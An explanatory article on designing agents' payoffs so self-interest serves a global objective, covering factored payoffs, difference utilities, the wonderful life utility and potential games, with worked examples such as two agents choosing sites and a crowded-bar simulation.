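# Designing agents' payoffs so that self-interest serves a global objective: difference utilities and the wonderful life utility

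## The design problem: one objective, many self-interested agents

Payoff design, which control engineers usually call utility design, is the problem of choosing what each agent in a group should try to maximise so that the group as a whole does well. The designer starts with a global objective, a function that scores everything the agents do together, and then writes a private payoff function for each agent. Each agent pursues only its own payoff. The agents might be routers in a data network, sensors scattered over a field, planetary rovers or computer programs. The best-known payoffs designed this way are difference utilities, which compare the actual outcome with the outcome after removing or replacing one agent's action.

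### Agents, actions and equilibria

Suppose there are $n$ agents. Each agent $i$ picks an action $z_i$, and the actions of all the agents form the joint action $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$. We write $z_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, so $z = (z_i, z_{-i})$. The global objective $G(z)$ assigns a number to every joint action, and the designer wants that number to be as high as possible. Agent $i$'s private payoff $g_i(z)$ is also a number, and it generally depends on what all the agents do. For example, the delay at one router depends on where the other routers send their traffic.

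"Self-interest" is a thin notion here. It means that an agent changes its action when the change would raise $g_i$, and that nothing else enters into the choice. An action $z_i$ is a best response to $z_{-i}$ if no other action would give agent $i$ a higher payoff while the others stay put. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action at which every agent is playing a best response, so that for every agent $i$ and every alternative $z_i'$,

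$$g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \ge g_i(z_i', z_{-i}).$$

This is called a pure Nash equilibrium because each agent chooses one action instead of randomising. Some games have no pure equilibrium, which matters below.

The designer judges joint actions by $G$. A global maximum is a joint action that no other joint action beats. At a local maximum, no agent can raise $G$ by changing its action alone, though two agents moving together might. For example, two people standing at either end of a heavy table are at a local maximum if $G$ would be higher with the table across the room but one person lifting alone would only tip it over. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari treat each agent's action as one coordinate of a search space, so a local maximum is a point where no step along a single axis raises $G$. They compare these points with the Nash equilibria,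 which depend only on the $g_i$. Since the local maxima depend only on $G$, the two are unrelated unless the designer chooses payoffs that connect them.

In much of this work the agents are reinforcement learners, programs that act, receive a number (the reward) reflecting their payoff, and shift towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. They can learn this way without a model of the system around them.

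### Why not simply give orders?

A designer who knows $G$ can try to work out the best joint action and tell every agent its part. This is probably the right approach for a handful of reliable machines on a good network, but it gets harder quickly as the group grows. If each of a hundred agents has ten options, there are $10^{100}$ joint actions, which is too many to search unless $G$ has special structure to exploit.

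Limited computing power is only one obstacle to central control. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) also describes systems whose parts cannot all communicate with a centre, and systems where nobody knows what a central processor should compute, even if it were powerful enough. *A Survey of Collectives* (Tumer and Wolpert) gives the example of communication satellites, which are hard to steer centrally because signals take time to arrive. It also raises the problem of breakdowns, since the more agents there are, the less likely it is that all of them work at once. A plan for two hundred rovers is wrong as soon as three of them stop, but rovers that respond to payoffs can rearrange themselves to fill the gap if the payoffs are well designed. Sometimes the planner has no power to command the agents, and *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor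 Coverage* (Marden and Wierman) gives transport as the standard case. It adds that a planner could keep control of sensors but might still prefer to build them as self-interested units.

Wolpert and Tumer think it is usually hopeless to design a large, noisy system of learning agents by modelling the whole system. The designer would have to model how the system behaves for each setting of its adjustable parts, then search for a setting that gives a high $G$. Such a model is hard to build and brittle, and even with a good one it may be impossible to work back from a high $G$ to the settings that produce it. They hope instead that the agents' own learning can handle most of the detail, so that the designer only has to choose the payoffs. They call this an inverse problem because it starts from the desired global behaviour, whereas most sciences of distributed systems start from given local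 rules and study the global behaviour that follows.

Economists study a similar inverse problem, mechanism design, in which they look for rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people with private preferences to act as the designer would like. The designer cannot choose those preferences, and people may lie about them. Gopalakrishnan (2010), in *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control*, notes that engineers, unlike economists, design the decision makers. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, say that the designer controls the agents' entire "psychology" and so doesn't need mechanisms to elicit honest reports. The designer has less freedom when each agent works for a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran language-model agents through 77 scenarios with a contested resource. In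 all four of their environments, group outcomes were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

### Payoffs and learning rules are separate choices

The agents' payoffs determine where the equilibria are, but not whether or how the agents will reach one. Li and Marden therefore split the work into two steps in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*. The designer first gives each agent a set of choices and its own objective function, then specifies a learning algorithm that leads the agents to a good operating point.

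Gopalakrishnan found that in most applications, designers had created the agents' payoffs and learning rules together, by hand, for one particular problem, which is laborious and makes the result hard to reuse. His alternative borrows the "hourglass" shape of the internet, where many kinds of applications and many kinds of physical networks meet at one narrow layer, the Internet Protocol. For agents, the narrow layer is a class of games. His main example is the potential game, in which a single function gives any agent's gain or loss when that agent alone changes its action. If the payoffs produce a potential game, the designer can use any existing learning rule that works on potential games and later swap it for another.

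The two choices are never completely independent. Gopalakrishnan himself warns that a learning rule that behaves well with one set of payoffs may behave badly with another. An agent must also be able to detect how its own action affects its payoff amid the effects of everyone else's actions, and a list of equilibria doesn't show whether it can. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari treat this requirement as equal in importance to the requirement that payoffs align with $G$.

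### Two lines of work

Difference utilities come from COllective INtelligence (COIN), a programme that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer ran at NASA's Ames Research Center and published on from 1999 onwards. They called $G$ the "world utility" and the agents' payoffs "private utilities". *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, describes an early test on packet routing. The programme's central payoff, the wonderful life utility, is roughly $G$ minus what $G$ would be without the agent. It is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have become if he had never been born.

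Control engineers and computer scientists, notably Jason Marden, Adam Wierman and Jeff Shamma, developed a second line of work. They adopted the wonderful life utility, crediting Wolpert and Tumer, and considered it alongside older ideas from economics about how to share costs and profits. Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, describe the approach as using game theory prescriptively, to build systems, whereas economists mostly use it to explain them.

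Tumer and Wolpert doubt that large adaptive systems spend much time at or near equilibrium, so they put a lot of effort into how easily an agent can learn from its payoff. Marden and Wierman mainly ask whether a pure equilibrium exists and how good it is. They also want payoffs that agents can compute quickly from local information and that, in some applications, add up exactly to the value produced.

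### Two agents, two sites

Suppose two agents each choose a site to cover. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4, and a second agent at the same site adds nothing. The pair does best by splitting up, for a total of 14. Now suppose that agents at the same site share its value equally, which seems fair and only requires each agent to know who else is there.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 | $G$ |
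|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A | B | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| B | A | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If agent 1 is at A, agent 2 receives 5 for going to A and 4 for going to B. If agent 1 is at B, agent 2 receives 10 for going to A and 2 for going to B. A is therefore agent 2's best response either way, and the same is true for agent 1. The only Nash equilibrium has both agents at A, where $G$ is 10.

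In the good arrangement, agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at B. If agent 2 moves to A, its payoff rises from 4 to 5, while agent 1's falls by 5. Agent 2's entire new payoff comes from agent 1, so the missing 4 is the value of site B, which no one now collects. Agent 2's payoff reflects the loss of site B, because agent 2 gives up the 4 it earned there, but it doesn't reflect agent 1's loss of 5.

More generally, suppose the sites are worth $a$ and $b$, with $a > b$. Both agents crowd onto the better site whenever $b < a/2$, and the pair forgoes $b$. This loss can approach, but never reach, a third of the total value available.

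In every row of the table the two payoffs add up to $G$, so any change that makes both agents better off must raise $G$. That isn't enough to make self-interested agents maximize $G$. Moving from the equilibrium to either of the 14-point arrangements would lower one agent's payoff by one unit, so there is no change that both would welcome, and in any case each agent chooses for itself. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point about rush-hour traffic. If each driver's payoff is how quickly that driver gets home, and $G$ is the sum of those payoffs, then a change that helps every driver raises $G$, but the road still jams.

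Better information would not solve the problem either. Both agents in the example already have full information. In routing experiments by Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, a conventional scheme had each router minimise the delay of its own traffic. It performed about 12.5% worse than the optimum, even though every router had full knowledge of the recent load on all the others.

With many agents, self-interest can destroy almost all of the value. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer simulated 168 agents who each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, a variant of a problem due to the economist Brian Arthur. A night with $x$ visitors produces value $\alpha x e^{-x/6}$, which peaks at six visitors and then falls. In one version only a single night counted, with $\alpha = 7$ for that night and zero for the rest. Equal sharing then gives each visitor $7e^{-x/6}$ on that night, which is tiny when the bar is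 packed but still more than the zero they would get on any other night, so every agent does best by going. Six visitors would produce a value of about 15.5, while all 168 together would produce less than $10^{-9}$. In the simulations equal sharing gave very poor results, which got worse as the agents learned to increase their own payoffs.

Equal sharing can also leave the agents with nowhere to settle. Marden and Wierman construct a case with two sites whose value depends on who is there. The first is worth 6 to the group if agent 1 is present, with or without agent 2, and 4 if agent 2 is there alone. The second is worth 5 with agent 1 alone, 1 with agent 2 alone and 10 with both. Start with both at the first site, earning 3 each:

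- Agent 1 leaves for the second site, where it earns 5.
- Agent 2 follows, since half of 10 beats the 4 it has on its own.
- Agent 1 goes back to the first site, where it can have 6 to itself.
- Agent 2, stuck with 1, goes back too, and they are where they began.

No pure equilibrium exists, and the agents reach the best arrangement, with both at the second site, but don't stay there. Marden and Wierman attribute this to payoffs that don't reflect what each agent contributes. Equal sharing does guarantee an equilibrium when a site's value depends only on how many agents are there, as with sites A and B, though it may be a poor one.

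One fix is to divide $G$ equally among all the agents, instead of dividing each site's value among the agents there. In the A and B example each agent would then receive $G/2$, which is 5 if both are at A and 7 if they split up. Agent 2 now gains by moving to B, and the payoffs still sum to $G$, so that requirement does not by itself cause the problem. Marden and Wierman show that under this rule any joint action that maximises $G$ is an equilibrium. But every agent needs to know what all the others have chosen and how $G$ depends on everyone's choices, which they regard as typically impractical.

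Sharing the total works because it removes the incentive for moves like agent 2's switch from B to A, which raised that agent's payoff by 1 but lowered the group's total by 4. Wolpert and Tumer call payoffs factored if a change by a single agent raises that agent's payoff exactly when it raises $G$.

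## Factored payoffs: when a private gain is always a global gain

Payoffs are factored if, for every agent $i$, every choice $z_{-i}$ by the other agents and every pair of actions $z_i$ and $z_i'$ open to agent $i$,

$$g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) > g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \iff G(z_i', z_{-i}) > G(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

Only agent $i$'s action changes in these comparisons. Because the condition covers each pair of actions in both orders, a change that lowers $g_i$ must also lower $G$, and a change that leaves $g_i$ the same must leave $G$ the same.

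Equal sharing fails this test in the example with sites worth 10 and 4. When agent 1 is at A, moving from B to A raises agent 2's payoff but lowers $G$. If agent 1 is at B instead, A is better than B for both agent 2 (10 against 2) and the group (14 against 4), but a single conflict is enough to make payoffs unfactored. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, suggests finer measures, such as the probability that a random change by one agent moves $g_i$ and $G$ in the same direction. Equal sharing scores one half here if all moves are equally likely.

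### Which payoffs are factored?

There is a simple description of all of them. Payoffs are factored if and only if, for each agent $i$, we can write

$$g_i(z) = \Phi_i\big(z_{-i},\, G(z)\big),$$

where, for each fixed $z_{-i}$, the function $\Phi_i$ strictly increases in $G$ over the values that $G$ can take. So an agent's payoff may depend on the others' actions in any way at all, but its own action can only matter through $G$. Wolpert and Tumer proved a version of this theorem for smooth functions in 1999. When each agent has finitely many actions, the proof needs no calculus.

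One direction is easy to prove. If the payoffs have this form and the other agents' actions are fixed, then $g_i$ is a strictly increasing function of $G$, so a change by agent $i$ raises $g_i$ exactly when it raises $G$.

For the other direction, suppose the payoffs are factored. We have to construct $\Phi_i$:

1. Fix the others' actions $z_{-i}$ and list the different values that $G$ takes as agent $i$ runs through its own actions.
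2. For each value $\gamma$ on the list, pick an action of agent $i$ that produces it, and set $\Phi_i(z_{-i}, \gamma)$ equal to agent $i$'s payoff from that action.
3. If several actions produce the same $\gamma$, it doesn't matter which we pick, because actions that tie on $G$ also tie on $g_i$.
4. If $\gamma'$ is larger than $\gamma$, an action that produces $\gamma'$ must also give the agent a higher payoff. So $\Phi_i$ is strictly increasing.
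5. Do the same for every other choice of $z_{-i}$.

For example, suppose an agent's four actions produce values of 3, 8, 8 and 12 for $G$. Payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would be factored, and so would −50, 7, 7 and 1,000. When the other agents change their actions, the designer can use a completely different set of numbers.

This leaves room for some very strange payoffs. Here is a factored design for the two sites:

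| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A | B | 101 | 1 | 14 |
| B | A | 1 | 101 | 14 |
| B | B | 100 | 100 | 4 |

Each agent does best by going wherever the other is not, which is also best for $G$. But both agents earn 100 when $G$ is at its lowest, and nothing when $G$ is 10. If they could sign a binding contract, they might well agree to meet at B.

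One agent's gain can also hurt the other badly. If both are at B and agent 1 moves to A, agent 1 gains 1 and $G$ rises by 10, but agent 2 loses 99. Wolpert and Tumer warn that improvements under factored payoffs can have "arbitrarily adverse effects on other private utilities". This is harmless if the designer cares only about $G$ and the agents are machines, but it would matter a lot if the payoffs were people's wages.

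Factoredness is also useful when agents choose imperfectly. Wolpert and Tumer define the "intelligence" of an agent's action as the fraction of its possible actions that would have done no better. With factored payoffs, an action gets the same score under $g_i$ as under $G$, because both rank the agent's options identically. An action that does at least as well as 90% of the agent's options by $g_i$ therefore does so by $G$ too, even if the agents are not at an equilibrium. But the score only measures rank, so the remaining 10% could be far better for $G$.

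### Two conditions that don't work

The two-site example showed that it isn't enough for the payoffs to add up to $G$, or for every change that benefits all the agents to raise $G$. The prisoner's dilemma is a starker case. It satisfies both conditions and still leads self-interested agents to the worst possible value of $G$. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, uses the following payoffs, to which we can add a global objective equal to their sum:

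| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does, so both defect and $G$ ends up at 2. Each defection lowers the other agent's payoff by 5, so $G$ falls by 4. The payoffs are as far from factored as possible, because whenever one agent changes its action, its payoff and $G$ move in opposite directions.

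Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would benefit both agents and raise $G$, as the conditions require. But neither agent can make that change alone, and each would lose by cooperating while the other still defects.

Wolpert and Tumer call payoffs "weakly trivial" if every change that benefits all the agents raises $G$. They find this property useful in markets where agents can refuse a loss. If contracts guarantee the outcome of each trade, and agents accept only trades that raise their own payoffs, $G$ can't fall below its starting value. A rush-hour driver can't refuse a loss in this way, because other drivers don't need permission to join the road.

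Factored payoffs need not be weakly trivial either. In the strange design above, both agents gain 100 if they move together from A to B, while $G$ falls from 10 to 4. This is possible because factoredness restricts only how payoffs change when one agent moves alone.

### The team payoff and difference utilities

The simplest factored design is the team payoff, which gives every agent $G$, so that $g_i = G$ for all $i$. Wolpert and Tumer call the resulting game a team game, and game theorists also call it an identical-interest game. Dividing $G$ equally among all $n$ agents has the same effect on their choices, because $G/n$ rises exactly when $G$ does.

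Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare this to a company that gives its employees stock options, so that what is good for an employee is also good for the company. Shares would make the analogy slightly closer, because an option pays nothing until the share price passes a set level. Below that level, an employee could help the company without any change in pay, which the definition rules out.

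Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, report that agents who received the team payoff $G$ eventually reached the global optimum in the bar simulations where equal sharing had failed. This took 6,500 simulated weeks when all seven nights counted equally, because an agent in such a large group can hardly detect its own effect on $G$. Each agent also had to know $G$, which required collecting attendance figures for the whole week.

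Designers can change the payoff without losing factoredness by subtracting something the agent can't influence. A difference utility has the form

$$g_i(z) = G(z) - D_i(z_{-i}),$$

where $D_i$ can be any function of the others' actions. To see that this is factored, let agent $i$ switch from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while the others stay put. Then $D_i$ cancels:

$$g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

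The agent gains exactly what the group gains. The team payoff is the special case in which $D_i$ is zero.

Suppose, for example, that a group of rovers collects data and $G$ is the total value of the data from the north and south of a crater. If one rover can only work in the north and has no effect on the southern data, the designer can subtract the value of that data from the rover's payoff. The rover then doesn't need any information about the south. Each agent can have a different $D_i$, and choosing it well is most of the skill in designing these payoffs.

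Wolpert allows a slightly more general form, $\beta_i(z_{-i})\,[G(z) - D_i(z_{-i})]$, where the multiplier $\beta_i$ is positive and depends only on the others' actions. This payoff is still factored, because it strictly increases in $G$ for any fixed $z_{-i}$, but the agent's gain no longer has to equal the group's.

Subtracting $D_i$ never changes which action is best for an agent. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) uses the same fact to simplify its payoffs without changing the sequence of best responses. All difference utilities for a given $G$, including the team payoff, therefore have the same equilibria. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses this to calculate the worst-case quality of the team payoff's equilibria from a different difference utility. So if one difference utility works better than another in practice, the reason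 must be something other than their equilibria, such as how quickly agents can learn or how much information they need.

### Potential games

Economists arrived at nearly the same idea from another direction. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games, the class that Gopalakrishnan later used as his main example of a narrow layer between payoffs and learning rules. A game has an exact potential $P$ if, whenever one agent changes its action alone,

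$$g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = P(z_i', z_{-i}) - P(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

It has an ordinal potential if the two differences merely agree on whether the change is an improvement:

$$g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) > g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \iff P(z_i', z_{-i}) > P(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

If we put $G$ in place of $P$, the ordinal condition becomes the definition of factored payoffs, so payoffs are factored exactly when $G$ is an ordinal potential for the game they create.

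Likewise, $G$ is an exact potential if and only if every agent's payoff is a difference utility. We have already seen that a difference utility gives an agent the same gain as $G$, which makes $G$ an exact potential. Conversely, if $G$ is an exact potential, then $g_i - G$ stays the same whenever agent $i$ alone changes its action, so it depends only on $z_{-i}$. Writing it as $-D_i(z_{-i})$ gives $g_i = G - D_i(z_{-i})$, which is a difference utility. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) presents one difference utility, the wonderful life utility, as a way to build a potential game from a global objective.

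The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters which function is the potential. Yildiz gives it an exact potential $P$ equal to the number of agents who defect. Defecting always raises both the agent's payoff and the potential by 1. But $G$ in our table equals $10 - 4P$, so each defection lowers $G$ by 4. A designer who only checks that the payoffs form a potential game could end up with agents that reliably settle on the worst outcome for $G$.

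Yildiz also has a version with an ordinal potential but no exact one. The payoffs are the same, except that agent 2 receives 2 instead of 1 when both defect. Start from mutual cooperation and go around the table one change at a time, adding up what each agent gains when it moves:

- Agent 1 defects and gains 1.
- Agent 2 defects and gains 2.
- Agent 1 goes back to cooperating and loses 1.
- Agent 2 goes back to cooperating and loses 1.

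The agents are back where they started, but the gains add up to 1. With an exact potential they would add up to zero, because the potential would have returned to its starting value. The number of defectors still works as an ordinal potential, since defecting always raises the defector's own payoff.

Wolpert and Tumer sometimes use "exact potential game" as another name for a team game. Monderer and Shapley's definition is broader and also includes games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which is not a team game.

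### What factoredness guarantees

If the payoffs are factored and each agent has finitely many actions, a change in one agent's action raises that agent's payoff exactly when it raises $G$. So the Nash equilibria are the local maxima of $G$, meaning the points where no agent can raise $G$ by changing its action alone.

Every global maximum of $G$ is therefore an equilibrium, since no change of actions can increase $G$ further. There are only finitely many joint actions, so at least one is a global maximum, and a pure equilibrium always exists. With infinitely many actions, $G$ might have no maximum, but it must have one if it is continuous and the action sets are closed and bounded.

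The agents can also find an equilibrium by moving one at a time, and only when a move raises the mover's payoff. Each move then raises $G$, so the agents can never return to a joint action they have left. As Yildiz notes for ordinal potential games in general, the process must stop at a pure equilibrium, in no more steps than there are joint actions. That limit is of little practical use when there are $10^{100}$ joint actions.

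When payoffs are not factored, an agent can gain from a move that lowers $G$. In Marden and Wierman's example, two agents under equal sharing never settle. Their first two moves raise $G$ from 6 to 10, but their moves back to the first site lower it to 7 and then to 6, even though each move raises the mover's payoff. With factored payoffs, neither agent would gain by moving back.

### What it does not guarantee

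Everything so far depends on agents moving one at a time. Suppose both agents are at site A under the team payoff, so that $G$ is 10. Each sees that moving to B would raise $G$ to 14. If both move at once, $G$ falls to 4. Each would now do better at A, but if they move together again, they return to where they began. Each agent correctly judged what its own move would do if the other stayed put. The payoffs alone don't solve this problem, so learning rules have to deal with it.

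An equilibrium can also fall short of the global maximum. Suppose the two people at either end of a heavy table get a $G$ of 3 if they leave it where it is, 0 if only one of them lifts, and 5 if they carry it across the room together. Leaving it is an equilibrium, because either person would lower $G$ by lifting alone. This would still be true if carrying it together gave a $G$ of 5 million. Without further assumptions about $G$, factoredness therefore doesn't limit how far an equilibrium can fall below the maximum.

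Wolpert and Tumer claim in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that factored systems can't suffer a tragedy of the commons. That is right if a tragedy means agents damaging $G$ one by one for their own benefit, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a group can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium because no agent can improve $G$ alone.

An equilibrium always exists, but the agents may never settle at one if some of them aren't trying to raise their payoffs. Wolpert constructs a team game in which one agent always chooses its best action and the other always chooses its worst. In a simplified version, each agent sets one of two switches, and $G$ is 1 if the switches match and 0 if they don't. The game has two equilibria, both with matching switches. If one agent keeps trying to match and a faulty one keeps trying not to, they never settle at either equilibrium, because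 no position of the switches satisfies them both.

Wolpert and Tumer describe a property that would rule out poor equilibria. They call a system "coordinated" if, whenever every agent's intelligence score is at least as high at one joint action as at another, $G$ is also at least as high. Every agent has the top score at an equilibrium, so in a coordinated system $G$ is at least as high there as anywhere else. The team payoff lacks this property in the table example, where two equilibria have different values of $G$. A designer could also make the best joint action the only equilibrium by rewarding each agent solely for doing its part in it, but this requires knowing the best joint action in advance.

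## The wonderful life utility: comparing the outcome with the agent's absence

Clamping an agent's action means replacing it with a fixed action while leaving everything else as it was. If $c_i$ is the fixed action for agent $i$, the wonderful life utility (WLU) is

$$\text{WLU}_i(z) = G(z) - G(c_i, z_{-i}).$$

The subtracted term depends only on the other agents' actions, so the WLU is a difference utility and therefore factored. In many applications $c_i$ means "absent", so the WLU is the agent's marginal contribution, which is the value the group produces minus what it would produce without that agent.

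### The two sites again

Site A is worth 10, site B is worth 4, and a second agent at the same site adds nothing. Suppose agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at B, so that $G$ is 14. Without agent 1, $G$ would be 4, so agent 1 receives 10. Without agent 2, $G$ would be 10, so agent 2 receives 4. The other cells work the same way:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | WLU of agent 1 | WLU of agent 2 | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
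| A | A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A | B | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| B | A | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If both agents are at A, either can raise its payoff from 0 to 4 by moving to B. If both are at B, either can raise its payoff from 0 to 10 by moving to A. Once they have split up, an agent that joins the other drops to 0. The only equilibria are therefore the two arrangements that cover both sites. Under equal sharing, agent 2 preferred A because it could take 5 from agent 1. Under the WLU, its payoff for joining agent 1 at A is 0 because agent 1 already covers that site.

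When both agents are at A, their payoffs add up to 0, although the site yields 10. Removing either agent would lose nothing, because the other would still be there. Removing both would lose all 10, but the WLU removes only one agent at a time. This mismatch between the payoffs and the value produced is harmless if the payoffs are just numbers inside machines, but not if the designer has to pay out exactly that value.

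*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives a general formula for problems of this kind. Suppose each agent picks a set of items, and $G$ is the total value of all the items that at least one agent picked. An agent's WLU is the total value of the items that only that agent picked.

The same subtraction fixes the crowding in the bar problem, where 168 agents under equal sharing all chose the one night that counted. With $x$ visitors, that night has a value of $7xe^{-x/6}$. A seventh visitor lowers the value from 15.45 to 15.26, but equal sharing still gives that visitor about 2.18. The WLU gives −0.19, which is worse than the zero available on any other night. An agent can compute its WLU from the attendance on its own night, so Wolpert and Tumer did not need the central attendance count that the team payoff requires.

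### What to clamp to

Sometimes an agent can't sensibly be treated as absent. A router that holds traffic has to send it somewhere, and $G$ may be undefined for a network with a missing router. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, instead choose the clamp in advance from the agent's own possible actions. The WLU then measures how much better the agent did than it would have with that default action. It is still factored, whichever action the designer picks.

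A designer can also compare the agent's action with an average one. In the bar problem, Wolpert and Tumer write an agent's choice as a list of seven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen night and a 0 for every other night. If the agent chooses all nights equally often, its average action has $1/7$ in every place, as if a seventh of a visitor turned up each night. The formula for the value of a night accepts fractions of a visitor, so the designer can clamp to this average action. The two-site example doesn't define a value for half an agent at site A, so there it is easier to calculate $G$ for each of the agent's possible actions and subtract the average from the actual $G$, which gives the aristocrat utility.

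Here is what agent 2 would receive under three of these designs. The last column assumes that agent 2 is equally likely to choose either site.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $G$ | Clamp to absent | Clamp to A | Subtract average $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A | B | 14 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | A | 14 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | B | 4 | 0 | −10 | −5 |

In every design, agent 2 gains 4 by choosing B over A when agent 1 is at A, and gains 10 by choosing A over B when agent 1 is at B. The designs differ only in the level of the payoffs, which can make the payoffs easier or harder to learn from.

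The designs also differ in what an agent has to know. In the bar problem, an agent that clamps to "absent" needs to know the attendance on its own night. If it clamps to a default night, say Monday, it also needs Monday's attendance, because clamping adds one visitor to that night. Clamping to the average action changes the attendance on all seven nights, so the agent needs all seven figures, as well as how often it chooses each night. Wolpert and Lawson point out that if the agent switches to a payoff based on its current habits, those habits are likely to change, and the payoff no longer matches them. A clamp fixed in advance does not have this problem.

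All these payoffs take more work to compute than the team payoff, which only requires somebody to measure $G$ and broadcast the number. For the WLU, somebody must also work out what $G$ would have been for a joint action that never happened, which requires a formula or a good model for $G$. That is easy with attendance figures but could be hard if $G$ were, say, the satisfaction of a thousand customers.

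### When an action has later effects

So far each agent has acted once. In most real systems, agents act repeatedly, and what one agent does now changes what others see and do later. Wolpert and Tumer handle this by defining $G$ over the whole history of the system, which is the state of every agent at every moment.

Clamping only the agent's present action is no longer enough. Suppose a leader chooses night 0 or night 1, and two followers always attend on the leader's night. The group earns 1 if all three attend on night 1 and 0 if they attend on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. The formula for $G$ also covers combinations that never occur. Suppose it gives 2 if the leader attends on night 0 and the followers attend on night 1.

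Now clamp the leader's choice to night 0, and leave the followers where they were:

- If the leader chose night 1, the actual value is 1 and the clamped value is 2, so the leader receives −1.
- If the leader chose night 0, both values are 0, so the leader receives 0.

The leader does better by choosing night 0, the wrong night. The followers' attendance depends on the leader's choice and stays in the subtracted term, so that term changes with the leader's choice and no longer cancels. If we clamp all three agents to night 0, the leader correctly receives 1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0. This example simplifies one that Wolpert and Tumer built to make the WLU fail.

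The states and actions that have to be clamped together form the agent's effect set. It contains the agent's present action and every later state or action, of any agent, that the present action can influence. Different agents' effect sets may overlap.

**Clamping the whole effect set makes the payoff factored.** The proof assumes that the system is deterministic, which Wolpert and Tumer ensure by counting any source of noise as part of the system's state. If everything before a given moment is fixed, along with what all the other agents do at that moment, then the remaining agent's action $a$ determines the rest of the history.

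1. Split the history into the effect set $E$ and everything else, $R$. By definition, $R$ is the same whatever the agent does, while $E$ may change with $a$. So the value of the actual history is $G(E(a), R)$.
2. Clamping replaces the whole of $E$ with fixed values $c$. The value of the clamped history is $G(c, R)$, which does not depend on $a$.
3. The agent's payoff is therefore $G(E(a), R) - G(c, R)$, which is $G$ minus a term that the agent's action can't change. That makes it a difference utility, so it is factored.

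When each agent acts only once, $E$ is the agent's action, and we get back the definition at the start of this section. The proof also works if we clamp more than the effect set, because what remains still doesn't depend on $a$. But if we clamp the entire history, the subtracted term is a constant, and the agent effectively has the team payoff. Clamping too much therefore keeps the payoff factored but loses some of the benefit of the subtraction.

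### A fictional counterfactual

The name "wonderful life" is slightly misleading. In the film, everyone else's life takes a different course without the hero. Calculating those changes in a real system would require a model of how the agents react to one another. The WLU avoids the need for one by evaluating $G$ on the actual history with the agent's effect set overwritten by fixed values. The overwritten history may be impossible. In the bar problem, the other agents in the clamped history still attend on the same nights, which they chose partly because of how crowded the bar had been.

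Wolpert and Tumer see this as a crucial strength of the WLU. The designer needs the actual history, the formula for $G$ and a list of what to clamp, but doesn't need to simulate what would have happened instead. The system's laws still matter because they determine what belongs on the list.

Re-running the system is a valid alternative. We replace the agent's first action with a fixed one, let the system run again from there, and subtract the resulting value of $G$. This payoff is factored too, because the re-run doesn't depend on what the agent actually did. But each agent needs its own re-run, which takes a lot of computation.

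Wolpert and Lawson found a shortcut for systems in which the final state is a linear function of the agents' first actions. Each agent's action adds a separate amount to the final state, so we can subtract that amount from the observed final state to find what it would have been if the agent's action had been zero. The agent only has to know how its own action affects the final state. If the final state also depends on products of two agents' actions, we also subtract the amount contributed by each product that involves the agent. For other nonlinear systems, Wolpert and Lawson approximate the re-run by assuming that a small change in the first action has a proportional effect on the final state.

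Wolpert and Lawson tested the shortcut on 50 agents with randomly generated linear dynamics. The agents did better with it than with the team payoff, even when they could observe only a quarter of the final state and the team-payoff agents could observe all of it. With three quarters of the state visible, a payoff that was not factored did better still. It used the partial view in both terms, whereas the factored version subtracted a partial view of the clamped state from the full $G$, which left the unseen part of the system in the payoff as noise. They put the unfactored payoff's degree of factoredness at about 90%, and the reduction in noise more than made up for the incomplete factoredness.

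### Guessing the effect set

A designer will rarely know an agent's exact effect set. In a system of learning agents, the set may include almost everything, since each action affects other agents' rewards and therefore what they later learn and do. Including too much in the estimated set slows learning but keeps the payoff factored, whereas the payoff may no longer be factored if the estimate leaves something out.

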